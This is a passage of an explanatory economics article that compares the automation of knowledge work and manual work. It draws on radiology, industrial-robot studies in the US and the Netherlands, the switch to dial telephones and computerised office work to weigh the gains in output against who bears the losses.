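# Automating knowledge work compared with automating manual work: the size of the gains and who bears the losses

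## Manual work, knowledge work and how automation creates gains and losses

Automation means that a machine takes over a task that a person used to do. For two centuries the best-known cases came from mills, farms and factories, though machines also took over much of the routine work of clerks and telephone operators. Artificial intelligence (AI) now extends automation much further into office work, such as drafting reports, writing computer code and interpreting medical images. Manual work is work whose main output requires someone to be physically present, such as assembling, driving, cleaning or building. Knowledge work is work whose main output is information, analysis, text, code or decisions. Nobody has settled which kind of automation could add more to economic output, or which people would lose more in each case.

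Until recently few economists studied the automation of knowledge work, because educated workers seemed safe. Machines were thought unable to exercise judgement or analyse problems. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) doubted this traditional view in *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation*, because AI was starting to do both. More than 100 million Americans had cognitive or knowledge-based jobs at the end of 2024, according to official figures cited by Ide and Talamàs (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, although he has more recently argued that AI may also expand some kinds of work.

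Forecasts like this have a poor record. *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026) goes back to 1589, when Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine for fear that it would reduce textile workers to beggary. John Maynard Keynes named this worry "technological unemployment" in 1930, and in 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would do any human work within 20 years. The predicted collapse in employment never came, but this is less reassuring than it looks, because the machines of 1589 or 1965 could do very little desk work.

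### Tasks and jobs: the radiologists

A job is made up of tasks, and machines usually take over some of those tasks before they replace the whole job. A famous forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, went wrong because it missed this difference. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, because within five years, or perhaps ten, software would read scans better than they did.

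Hinton was not far off about the software. Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes CheXNet, a model released in 2017 that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By early 2026, radiology accounted for about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that the US regulator had cleared, according to Smithsonian Magazine. But the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. In May 2026, employers had 7,469 radiology vacancies, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Hinton has since explained that his prediction was only about image analysis.

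The usual explanation for why automation hasn't eliminated radiologists' jobs is that reading scans takes up only part of their day. Mousa notes that researchers who followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest overseeing examinations, talking to other doctors, teaching and checking orders. The figure is weak evidence because it is old and covers only hospital staff, while many radiologists now read scans remotely and hardly meet a patient. Watts, writing for a trade site, cites research that puts the share at about 67%, along with a model that predicts a one-third cut in radiologists' hours over five years. If the higher figure is closer to the truth, the job is much less varied than people often say, and something else must have protected it.

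Law and insurance are plausible explanations. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final interpretation, and malpractice insurers commonly refuse to cover a diagnosis that software makes alone. The models' performance can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from hospitals that did not supply their training data.

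Automation can also increase demand for the work it speeds up. When hospitals replaced film with digital systems in the early 2000s, Vancouver General Hospital found that its radiologists became 98% more productive on CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. Doctors ordered more scans, and the rate of imaging among insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when something becomes cheaper or quicker and people use so much more of it that the total work involved does not fall.

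Some of today's shortage of radiologists has little to do with automation. The population is ageing, and the share of radiologists who leave the profession each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, according to the American College of Radiology (ACR). AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that supply grew only slightly faster than the population, from 11.1 radiologists per 100,000 Americans in 2010 to 11.5 in 2022. Radiologists' high pay is therefore poor evidence that AI raises the demand for doctors, though it is better evidence that AI can be good at a central task for years without eliminating the occupation.

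It is unclear how long that will last. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara won the first European clearance for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist looking at them, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Vara estimates that about 97% of screening images are normal, but the software will clear only those it classes as clearly normal, and a doctor will still read the rest. National guidelines decide whether anyone may use it this way, and the largest study behind the clearance tested the software as an aid to radiologists, so the amount of work it will remove is unknown. Automation is much more extensive in work that requires no licence. In content moderation, the checking of posts on social networks, machines make 94% of the decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram, according to Mousa.

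Radiology also shows how to interpret AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that current AI could do or speed up. Exposure measures what is possible, so a highly exposed occupation can still be short of staff.

O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, suggest that AI could preserve an occupation but close off entry to it, by taking over the routine work on which newcomers learn. They raise this as a concern and do not measure it. They do document a shortage in a related occupation, the technologists who carry out X-rays and CT scans. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 of them, some 600 fewer than a labour market of its size would normally have, and their median pay there is about $142,000 without a bachelor's degree.

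### Four kinds of work and the machines that do them

Jobs can be sorted by their output. Ide and Talamàs also sort them by whether people can codify the work, meaning write its steps down as rules. Combining the two criteria gives four categories, each with its own kind of machine.

| | Codifiable: the steps fit into written rules | Not codifiable: the know-how comes from practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
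| Manual | Robots | Physical AI (robots that AI controls) |
| Cognitive | Enterprise software | AI |

A welding robot repeats a path that an engineer programmed, and payroll software applies a formula. Neither can do work that can't be written down as rules. A good negotiator or an experienced nurse relies on what economists call tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and cannot fully put into words. AI can acquire some of it because it learns from examples. Physical AI would learn bodily skills the same way, for work such as caregiving or construction, but in 2025 Ide and Talamàs still described it as a future technology.

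The case for a large gain from automating knowledge work starts in the bottom right cell. An expert can be in only one place at a time, so in much knowledge work the expert's hours limit what a firm can produce. Ide and Talamàs point out that once a model has the knowledge, firms can apply it using all the computing power they have. Robots spread more slowly because, although their software can be copied just as easily, somebody has to build, install and repair every arm.

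Many jobs combine knowledge work with tasks that require physical presence. Surgery is cognitive work, but it also needs hands in the operating room. A teacher can send a lesson by video, but a class of eight-year-olds needs an adult in the room. Even radiology has a branch, interventional radiology, whose doctors perform procedures on patients. Researchers who want to quantify knowledge work therefore often measure remote work instead, meaning tasks that people can do entirely through a computer. Remote work is easier to measure, but it leaves out the surgeon's and the teacher's judgement, so it covers less than knowledge work as a whole.

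The line between manual and knowledge work also doesn't match the line between low and high pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo put clerks and bookkeepers in the same group as welders and assemblers, because machines had been taking over the routine tasks of all four for about 30 years.

### What happens to pay

If software can draft routine contracts, law firms need fewer junior lawyers for each contract, which puts downward pressure on their pay. The displacement effect is this fall in demand for a group of workers when machines take over their tasks.

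Contracts also become cheaper, so clients order more of them or spend the savings on something else. Firms that grow as a result hire many kinds of workers, perhaps including lawyers for the work the software cannot do. Economists call this the productivity effect. Automation makes production cheaper and increases output, which raises demand for all workers.

Meanwhile, some of the junior lawyers leave law and apply for jobs in human resources or local government. The ripple effect is that people already in those jobs face more competition and may earn less, even though their own tasks have not been automated.

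In the model of Acemoglu and Restrepo, the net change in a group's wage is its displacement effect plus its productivity effect, so theory alone does not determine whether the wage rises or falls. A machine that costs almost as much as the people it replaces displaces them as fully as a cheaper one would, but frees little money to create demand elsewhere. At first, a rush for machines drives up their price and reduces the gain. As firms build up more equipment, the price settles and the productivity effect grows. In the long run the total wage bill rises in the model, though the group that lost its tasks can still end up poorer than before. The model assumes that everyone who loses a task finds another at some wage, so it leaves out the months without work, which may be the worst part of being displaced.

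### How large the gain is, and who gets it

For small changes there is a simple rule. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, takes it from Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting:

gain in output ≈ the automated tasks' share of total cost × the proportional saving on those tasks

If machines can do tasks worth 5% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) at 30% lower cost, the gain is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, or 1.5% of GDP. Out of every $100, the economy would spend $3.50 on these tasks instead of $5, leaving $1.50 for something else.

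The $1.50 can go to different people. If firms compete hard, prices fall and buyers get it. If one company controls the machine, its owners can keep most of it as profit. Workers who remain may get some if their skills are scarce and the machine makes each of them more productive. The workers who used to do the tasks aren't guaranteed any of it, and if the whole $5 was wages, they have $5 of income to replace. The rule holds only if they move to other work of equal value. If they stay idle or take worse jobs, the economy gains less than 1.5% and could even lose.

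The rule also becomes inaccurate when costs fall a long way, because it counts only the saving on what the economy already buys. People use more of something when it gets cheaper, as doctors did with scans, and the value of the extra use depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements, so even an unlimited supply of architects' drawings will not get many houses built without bricklayers. When it is above 1, they are substitutes, and buyers can shift most of their spending to whichever has become cheap.

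The elasticity hardly matters when the saving is 30%. On the same 5% of GDP, the gain is about 1.7% with an elasticity of 0.5 and about 2.1% with an elasticity of 2, both close to the rule's 1.5%. When the saving is 90%, the rule gives 4.5%, an elasticity of 0.5 gives about 7%, and an elasticity of 2 gives about 45%. All of these figures assume that the freed workers and equipment move to other tasks. Two economists who agree on what the machine does and what it costs can therefore disagree about the gain by a factor of six, purely because they disagree about how well its output can substitute for everything else.

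When inputs are complements, the tasks that stay scarce, called bottlenecks, limit output however cheap the others become. In the model of the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, infinite productivity in today's software tasks would raise GDP by only about 2%, as Princeton (2026) summarised it. However, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that, within tasks, the productivity of machines in the United States has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. A gap of that size doubles the machine's relative advantage in a little over two decades, so a task that is barely worth automating today may bring a large saving later.

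Very large changes also alter how an economy divides its income between workers and the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and software. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. In the Jones and Tonetti scenario where machines eventually do every task, income grows without limit within about two centuries and the labour share falls to zero. Everybody could be rich in that world, but only by owning assets or receiving transfers from people who do.

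From here on, "upside" means the gain in total output, and "downside" means the losses of pay, work or status that fall on particular groups, including losses that don't show up in an average. Status is included because someone can keep their salary and still lose the expertise that made colleagues come to them for advice.

The 90-10 wage ratio, a common measure of pay inequality, divides the wage at the 90th percentile by the wage at the 10th. If those wages are $60 and $15 an hour, the ratio is 4. If automation cuts the higher wage to $45, the ratio falls to 3, but the person earning $15 is no better off.

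## Industrial robots in factories since 1990

Factory robots are the best-measured case of machines taking over manual work. An industrial robot works without an operator, and engineers can reprogram it for different tasks, such as welding, painting, assembling or packing. Looms and cranes do not count, because they have only one use or need an operator. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, counts industrial robots by country and industry, so economists can compare places and years. Robots for homes and building sites are newer and hardly appear in the counts.

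The number of industrial robots in the United States quadrupled between 1993 and 2007, according to Brown's article for MIT's business school, *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs*. The country still had only about one robot for every thousand workers, compared with 1.6 in Europe. Carmakers owned 38% of the robots.

### Comparing car towns with other towns

To estimate what these robots did to American workers, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared places that differed in their industries. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. The IFR does not record which town a robot went to, so they inferred it from the industries that each zone had before robots spread:

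exposure of a zone = sum over industries of (the industry's share of the zone's jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

Suppose that carmakers added 7.5 robots per thousand workers and no other industry added any. A town with 20% of its jobs in car plants would have an exposure of 0.20 × 7.5 = 1.5 robots per thousand workers, while a town with 2% would have an exposure of 0.15. Acemoglu and Restrepo looked at whether employment and wages did worse after 1990 in places with higher exposure.

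This comparison would be misleading if American firms bought robots because their industry was already in trouble. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used how fast the same industries were adopting robots in five European countries. An industry that automated in both places probably did so because robots had become better at its tasks. But firms in both places could also have bought robots in response to a shared problem, such as cheap imports from China, so Acemoglu and Restrepo also controlled for each zone's exposure to Chinese imports.

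They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment rate (the share of its population in work) by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%, relative to a zone with no robots. That is about six jobs lost per robot. In the example, the car town's employment rate would be about half a point lower than the other town's, and its wages about 1% lower.

Comparing local areas misses any part of the productivity effect that reaches all of them equally, such as the jobs that cheaper cars create across the country. Acemoglu and Restrepo added this part using a model of trade between areas. They estimated that, nationally, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. That comes to 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 jobs out of roughly 150 million.

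The national figure is less certain than the local one, and it has changed since the first draft. That draft, Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2017), reported a national loss of 5.6 jobs per robot. It also gave a lower estimate, which counted only the losses in the industries that used the most robots and assumed that the other losses had other causes.

| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Employment rate (percentage points) | Wages | Jobs lost per robot |
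| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 draft, local | −0.37 | −0.73% | 6.2 |
| 2017 draft, national | −0.34 | −0.5% | 5.6 |
| 2017 draft, national, most robot-heavy industries only | −0.18 | −0.25% | 3 |
| 2020 article, local | −0.39 | −0.77% | about 6 |
| 2020 article, national | −0.2 | −0.42% | 3.3 |

The local estimate hardly changed between the two versions, but the main national estimate fell by about 40%. The local estimate comes from the data, while the national one also depends on assumptions about how much money robots save, how easily buyers switch between products and how readily people take jobs when wages change. A range of three to six jobs lost nationally per robot is therefore safer to use than the single figure of 3.3.

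The local result held up well when Acemoglu and Restrepo tested it. The zones that later got the most robots had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990. Output grew in the industries that adopted the most robots, so these industries were not simply in decline. Investment in computers and in equipment generally did not reduce employment and was, if anything, associated with higher employment. This fits the theory, in which only machines that take over people's tasks displace workers.

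The car industry's share of local jobs accounts for 67% of the difference in exposure between zones, so anything else that happened to car towns after 1990 could distort the estimate. To address this, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effect of robots in car plants and in all other industries separately. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.46 points when carmakers installed it and by 0.37 points when other industries did, a gap well within the margin of error. The wage estimate for the other industries is much less precise, and in some versions it could be zero.

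The total loss stayed small because there were few robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo projected that if the world's robots quadrupled by 2025, the American employment rate would be 1 percentage point lower and wage growth over the decade would be 2% lower.

### What robots added to output

The standard estimate of the gain comes from *Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018), a study of 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. By this estimate, robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of labour productivity (output per hour of work), or about 5% over the 14 years. Robots also lowered the prices of the goods they helped to make.

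Graetz and Michaels compared industries across countries. To separate the effect of robots from other reasons for growth, they used the fact that robots are good at particular tasks. They marked American occupations as replaceable if their titles contained words such as "welding" or "painting". Industries that had relied heavily on these occupations had more reason to buy robots, whatever else was happening to them.

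Graetz and Michaels (2015) reported in an earlier summary, *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?*, that robots raised average wages and did not reduce the labour share. They found no large fall in total employment, but some evidence that workers with low and middle skills lost jobs. These findings need not contradict the American result, because the two comparisons measure different things. An industry in one country can lose jobs relative to the same industry elsewhere without any change in national employment. Western Europe also had more robots per worker than the United States, and workers there may have had better protection.

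Even a real gain of 5% does not guarantee that most workers benefit, because automation can move a lot of income between groups while adding little to output. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, concluded that this happened in the United States, where the productivity gains from automation were modest. They attributed 50–70% of the changes in the country's wage structure over four decades to falling relative pay among groups of workers who specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly.

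This figure covers specialised software, which took over routine office work, as well as robots, though it is often taken as the effect of robots alone. It is also a statistical share, so it depends on how well the method separates automation from other setbacks the same groups of workers faced in those decades, including import competition and the decline of unions.

### Winners and losers inside Dutch firms

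Averages for towns and industries cannot show what happens to individual workers when their firm buys a robot. To study this, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (*Robots and Workers*, 2025) linked Dutch import records to tax records for 2009–2020. They counted a firm as a robot adopter once it had imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots. Only 218 of about 47,000 firms met this threshold, but they employed nearly 7% of the workers in the sample.

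Compared with similar firms that had no robots, firms that adopted them increased their output by about 15% and their total hours of work by about 4%, while their labour share fell by nearly 5 percentage points.

Acemoglu and colleagues then divided workers into those directly and indirectly affected by robots. Directly affected workers were those whose tasks a robot could do, which in the main version meant blue-collar workers in routine jobs, about one worker in ten. Everyone else, including engineers, managers and salespeople, was indirectly affected. After a firm adopted robots, hourly pay fell by about 5% for directly affected workers and rose by about 3.5% for the others. The results were similar when they defined the directly affected group by replaceable occupations or by low education.

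These figures overstate the effects on individual workers. Firms that later bought robots already employed people with higher earning power in the jobs that robots could not do, and the pay of such people was growing faster anyway. When Acemoglu and colleagues followed the same workers over time, the gain for indirectly affected workers shrank to 1.5% and the loss for directly affected workers to about 1%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The abstract describes the reduction as about half, which is true for indirectly affected workers, but the loss for blue-collar routine workers shrank by more than four-fifths.

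The pay gap between the two groups is better established than the loss itself. Within the same firm and year, blue-collar routine workers' pay fell about 2.3% behind their colleagues'. Directly affected workers were also less likely than their colleagues to stay in work, but only slightly, perhaps because Dutch law makes it hard to dismiss people. In the United States, where employers can lay workers off much more easily, the same robots might lead to more job losses but smaller pay losses.

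The Dutch records also help explain why studies of firms usually make robots look good for employment, while studies of regions often do not. A firm that automates can take customers from its rivals. Acemoglu and colleagues found that when robot users' share of an industry's sales was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between firms), hours worked at the firms without robots fell by 6%. A study that covers only adopters includes the jobs they add but misses the jobs their competitors cut. Brown describes the same pattern in France, where manufacturers that bought robots became more productive and profitable while employment in their industries fell.

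### Did the losses turn into gains after 2010?

Most of the American evidence for losses comes from before 2008. Chung and Lee (2023), in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, applied a similar method to the same 722 zones for 2005–2016 and found that robots reduced employment and wages in the early years and raised them in the later ones.

Stanford HAI's *Why Robots and AI May Not Herald a Job Apocalypse* (2020), an article about the working paper from a Stanford AI institute, gives a loss of about 45 factory jobs per robot for 2005–2010 and a gain of 13 or 14 jobs per robot for 2011–2016. In the earlier period, wages fell by 6.8% for each additional robot per thousand workers. ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, reports that the published version puts the later gain at 13 to 16 jobs, and treats the result as a sign that robots do not displace workers overall.

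Lee offers two explanations. One is that firms need time to reorganise production around robots, so the gains in productivity and the resulting growth come late. The other is that companies have begun to use robots alongside people. Some car plants have tried "co-bots", which do the heavy lifting while workers handle details such as customising a vehicle. The first explanation matches the slow growth of the productivity effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. Sequeira, Garrido and Santos (2020), in *Robots are not always bad for employment and wages*, similarly found that in the American data for 1990–2007 the effect on employment turned positive once robots passed a certain level in local industry.

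However, the estimate for the early years is hard to believe. A loss of 45 jobs per robot is about seven times the local loss of six that Acemoglu and Restrepo found. Even six was large, though they considered it consistent with case studies of how much work a robot does. Something other than robots was probably hurting the same places. The years 2005–2010 include the financial crisis, when car sales collapsed and General Motors and Chrysler went bankrupt. Car sales recovered strongly over the next few years. Car towns had the most robots, so this slump and recovery would look like robots destroying jobs and then creating them. Chung and Lee found that the car industry was the main reason for the reversal.

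Acemoglu and Restrepo extended their estimates to 2014 and still found that robots lowered employment and wages, whether the period began in 1990 or 2000. This is only a partial reply, because a window that starts in 2000 mixes the losses of the early years with any gains after 2010. Their warning that other shocks to car towns could distort the results also applies to their own work, although their case is stronger because they found similar job losses outside the car industry. The evidence that robots reduced employment in exposed American towns up to 2007 is strong. It is unclear whether they still did so in the 2010s, and the case for 13 or more new jobs per robot is weak.

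### Minimum wages and the decision to buy a robot

Firms buy robots when robots are cheaper than workers, so a law that raises pay can speed up automation. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, and four colleagues tested this with census and customs records for about 240,000 American manufacturers between 1992 and 2021. They counted a firm as an adopter when it began importing robots from countries such as Japan and Germany. When the minimum wage rose 10%, firms were about 8% more likely to adopt robots, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*. The 8% is relative to a low rate, so if 10 firms in every thousand would have adopted robots anyway, nearly 11 would after the rise.

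States with high minimum wages differ from other states in many ways, so the economists also compared firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. These firms share a local economy but face different minimum wages. The result was almost the same, at 8.4%. Researchers have found similar responses in China, in Germany after it introduced a national minimum wage in 2015, and in Turkey after a 33.5% increase in 2016.

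Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure what happened to the workers, but their result bears on the size of the gain. If a firm buys a robot only because the minimum wage went up, the robot was not worth buying at the old wage. It now saves the firm money but probably adds little to what the economy produces, and the workers it replaces are among the lowest paid. Some workers may gain from a higher minimum wage while others lose their jobs to a machine, and studies that count only robots can't show how many are in each group.

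### Who lost, and for how long

In the United States, the losses fell mainly on machinists, assemblers, welders and people who move materials around a plant. Workers without a college degree lost far more than graduates, but graduates did not gain either. In the 2017 draft, Acemoglu and Restrepo found no occupation or level of education with job gains that offset the losses. This surprised them, because other new technologies have often raised the demand for educated workers. The Dutch workers who gained had jobs at the firms that bought the robots. There may have been no similar group in American towns where the local plants needed fewer people.

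Men lost slightly more jobs than women. Men's losses were mostly in manufacturing, while women's were mostly outside it, in industries that had hardly any robots. This suggests that the losses spread through the local economy.

Brown reports that Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated losses in construction, retail and personal services as well as in factories. Losses can spread to these industries because laid-off factory workers spend less in local shops and because some of them compete for lower-paid jobs (the ripple effect). House prices and rents also fell in exposed zones, so people who had never worked in a factory lost part of the value of their homes. Wage income fell sharply, but income from other sources, such as investments, did not change, possibly because the owners of the firms that gained from robots lived elsewhere.

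Detroit was the most exposed area in the United States, and the old industrial states of the Midwest and parts of Texas were also hit hard, while much of the country saw few robots. Job losses need not spread beyond the factory. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research on Germany, where robots also reduced manufacturing employment but other local jobs grew enough to make up for it. A new job in a shop or warehouse may still pay less than the old one on the assembly line.

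Most of the Americans who lost out did not move away. For every additional robot per thousand workers, an area's total employment fell by about 2%. About a quarter of this fall came from a smaller population, and the rest from people who stayed but were no longer working. About three-quarters of those without work were not looking for a job, so they were not counted as unemployed. More people claimed retirement and disability benefits, which are general programmes rather than aid for displaced factory workers.

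Comparisons spanning 17 years still showed these losses, but they do not show how long any one person's loss lasted. A town's employment rate can recover because younger people find work, even if the welders who lost their jobs never do. The Dutch records follow individuals, but Acemoglu and colleagues focused on the year after a firm adopted robots because their data covered too few years to study long-run effects reliably.

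## Telephone operators and office clerks

Machines were replacing white-collar workers decades before robots reached car plants. Telephone operators and bookkeepers handled information instead of materials, but much of their work followed fixed procedures that engineers could build machines to carry out.

### The switch to dial telephones

In the early twentieth century, an operator connected each telephone call by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, was the country's largest employer by the early 1920s, and operators made up about half of its workforce. Most were young, white, American-born women. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) estimates that about 14% of white American-born women from the generation born around 1900 worked as operators at some point. The job paid mid-range wages for young women, and companies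 generally expected a high school education.

Dial telephones let callers connect their own calls. Each turn of the dial sent an electrical pulse that moved switches at the exchange. The technology dates from the 1880s, but AT&T took nearly a century to replace its operators with it, as Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) describe in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. The company began in the late 1910s because its network was outgrowing manual switching. Each new subscriber needed to reach all the existing ones, so the number of possible connections grew much faster than the number of customers. Dial service reached 32% of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

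AT&T's local companies converted one exchange at a time, and similar places sometimes switched many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not get it until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross dated the switch in each city from company archives and some 26,000 newspaper pages. They then used census records to compare 261 cities that switched by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that did not. All had at most 100,000 people in 1920, because larger cities usually converted in stages. Bigger cities tended to switch earlier, so the comparison allows for different trends in cities of different sizes.

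The switch took a few minutes and immediately reduced hiring. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50–80%, which removed nearly 2% of all the jobs that young, white, American-born women held in these cities.

### What happened to the operators

Women are hard to follow from one census to the next because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people had linked their ancestors' records. They followed more than 27,000 operators for ten years and compared them with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

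Even in cities that kept manual exchanges, only about a quarter of operators were still in the job ten years later, and dial service cut that share by about a third. The women over 25, who were more likely to have made a career of it, lost the most. Ten years later they were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job, in an age group where 57% were still working. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain.

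Operators who stayed in work were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. On average, their occupations paid 5–6% less than they would have without automation. The census did not record wages until 1940, so this figure uses the typical pay in each occupation and misses any pay cut a woman took by starting at the bottom of a new trade.

The family trees could also hide some of the losses, because women who never had children have no descendants to trace their records and are less likely to appear in them. Feigenbaum and Gross reweighted their sample to make it more representative, but they could only use what the first census recorded about each woman, before the switch.

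A 1933 government survey covered 78 operators in two cities who had lost their jobs to dial service. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had found jobs in other industries, and the other 27 were in neither group. Many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less. The telephone companies asked local businesses to help the operators find work, but this did not make up for lower pay.

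### The young women who came next

Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. Their rates of employment, marriage and school attendance were about the same as they would have been without dial service. The lost operator jobs amounted to only 0.66% of all young women in the group, which is less than the margin of error on their employment rate, about 0.8 percentage points either way. A lasting loss of jobs is unlikely, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule it out completely.

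Some of the replacement jobs paid less. Among young women in work, the share who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share who were typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points. Typists earned about as much as operators, but waitresses earned less. Women aged 21–25 moved into both kinds of job and kept roughly the same occupational pay. Those aged 16–20 went mainly into restaurants, and their occupational pay fell by about 2%.

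Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that the women who took these jobs had pushed other groups out, or that wages had fallen to make room for them, although their wage data could not detect a change smaller than about 10%. Most of the growth in typing and secretarial work came in local industries that had never employed such workers before. For example, a doctor who had been unable to compete with the telephone company for staff could now hire a medical stenographer to take notes. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that new kinds of work offset automation partly by creating new expertise that employers pay extra for.

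This recovery depended on the local economy. In cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the switch. The recovery was also weaker in manufacturing cities, where most jobs were for men.

Telephone customers gained little at first. Rates usually went up after a city switched to dial, because AT&T cited the cost of the new equipment when it asked regulators for an increase. Feigenbaum and Gross calculate that dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone. These figures compare dial service with the old manual service, so they leave out what it would have cost to keep expanding a manual network. They do show that cheaper calls did not create the new jobs. The displacement effect was large and the productivity effect outside the telephone industry was close to zero, yet other employers found uses for the workers.

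Dial service also changed who worked as an operator. The number of operators in the telephone industry rose to 182,000 in 1930, because the network was growing and most cities still had manual exchanges, then fell to 153,000 by 1940. Machines had taken over local calls, and operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, which needed more experienced staff. Operating had been a common first job for young women, and in 1920, 69% of operators were white, American-born women aged 16–25. By 1940 only 28% were, as the job shifted to older women.

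### Computers and routine office work

Until the 1970s, new office machines had mostly increased the demand for clerks, because offices produced more paperwork and needed people to process it. Computers could do the processing as well. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) explained which jobs this would affect. It classed tasks as "routine" if they can be written as explicit rules, which includes adding up a ledger and moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line, but not managing people or making a legal argument.

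Their model treats computers and routine workers as perfect substitutes:

output = (routine labour + computers)^(1−β) × (non-routine labour)^β

Here β is the share of non-routine work in production. Since a firm can buy a computer instead, the wage for a unit of routine work cannot stay above the cost of doing it by computer. When computers get cheaper, that wage falls by the same proportion. Firms then use more routine input, which makes each non-routine worker more productive, as when a lawyer can search past cases quickly. If β is 0.5, a 1% fall in the price of computing widens the gap between non-routine and routine wages by about 2%. Some routine workers then move to non-routine work, if they can do it.

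Autor and colleagues combined US government ratings of each occupation's tasks with employment data for 1960–1998. They ranked jobs on a scale where 50 was the average in 1960. Between 1970 and 1998, the average job fell 8.7 points for routine cognitive tasks and 4.3 points for routine manual ones, and rose 6.8 points for analytical tasks and 11.5 points for tasks that involve managing or dealing with people. Routine work had been growing in the 1960s, so the decline began at about the time computers spread. The categories are rough. For example, the rating for routine cognitive work measures how much a job requires working to set limits and standards, which applies to machinists as well as bookkeepers.

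Industries that did more routine work in 1960 adopted computers faster. Where the share of routine tasks was 10 percentage points higher, the use of computers at work was on average about 13 percentage points higher by 1997. But the routine share explains only a tenth of the variation in adoption between industries, so other factors mattered more.

Autor and colleagues conclude that the shift away from routine tasks can explain 60% of the rise in demand for college graduates, relative to other workers, between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of this came from changes in the work done within occupations that kept the same name, such as secretary, so counts of job titles miss it. None of these estimates measures how much office computers added to output.

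### Who moved up and who moved down

Many routine jobs, in offices as well as factories, were in the middle of the pay range. From the 1990s the American labour market "hollowed out", as Deming (2015) puts it, because computers replaced workers in these jobs and made highly skilled workers more productive. Employment in the middle of the pay range shrank relative to the top and the bottom, which economists call job polarization.

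College graduates did best. The college wage premium, the extra pay that graduates earn compared with people who finished only high school, rose from 1980 until about 2015 and has been flat since, according to Katz (2025, *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*). Katz estimates that rising returns to education explain 75% of the growth in American wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 33% between 2000 and 2023.

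Computers are only part of the reason educated workers' pay rose. Americans born in 1951 had nearly six more years of schooling than those born in 1876, a gain of about 0.8 years per decade. For people born after 1951, the gain slowed to 0.27 years per decade. Demand for educated workers kept growing while their supply grew more slowly, so their pay would have risen even if technology had continued to change at its earlier pace. Katz's model of supply and demand predicts a higher wage premium for graduates in the 2020s than they earn. Their advantage stopped growing several years before ChatGPT was released, so generative AI cannot have started the stall.

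People without degrees who lost routine work often had to look for lower-paid jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo's work on wage inequality suggests that displaced routine workers mainly pushed down the pay of less educated workers, an example of the ripple effect. These studies follow occupations and groups over time, so they can't show how many individual clerks became managers or shop assistants.

### Why machines took the middle

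The usual explanation for polarization is that cleaning a hotel room and running a company both require tacit knowledge, while the routine jobs in between follow rules and so are easier to automate. *Automation and Polarization* (Acemoglu and Loebbing, 2026) adds that low-paid work is often too cheap to be worth automating.

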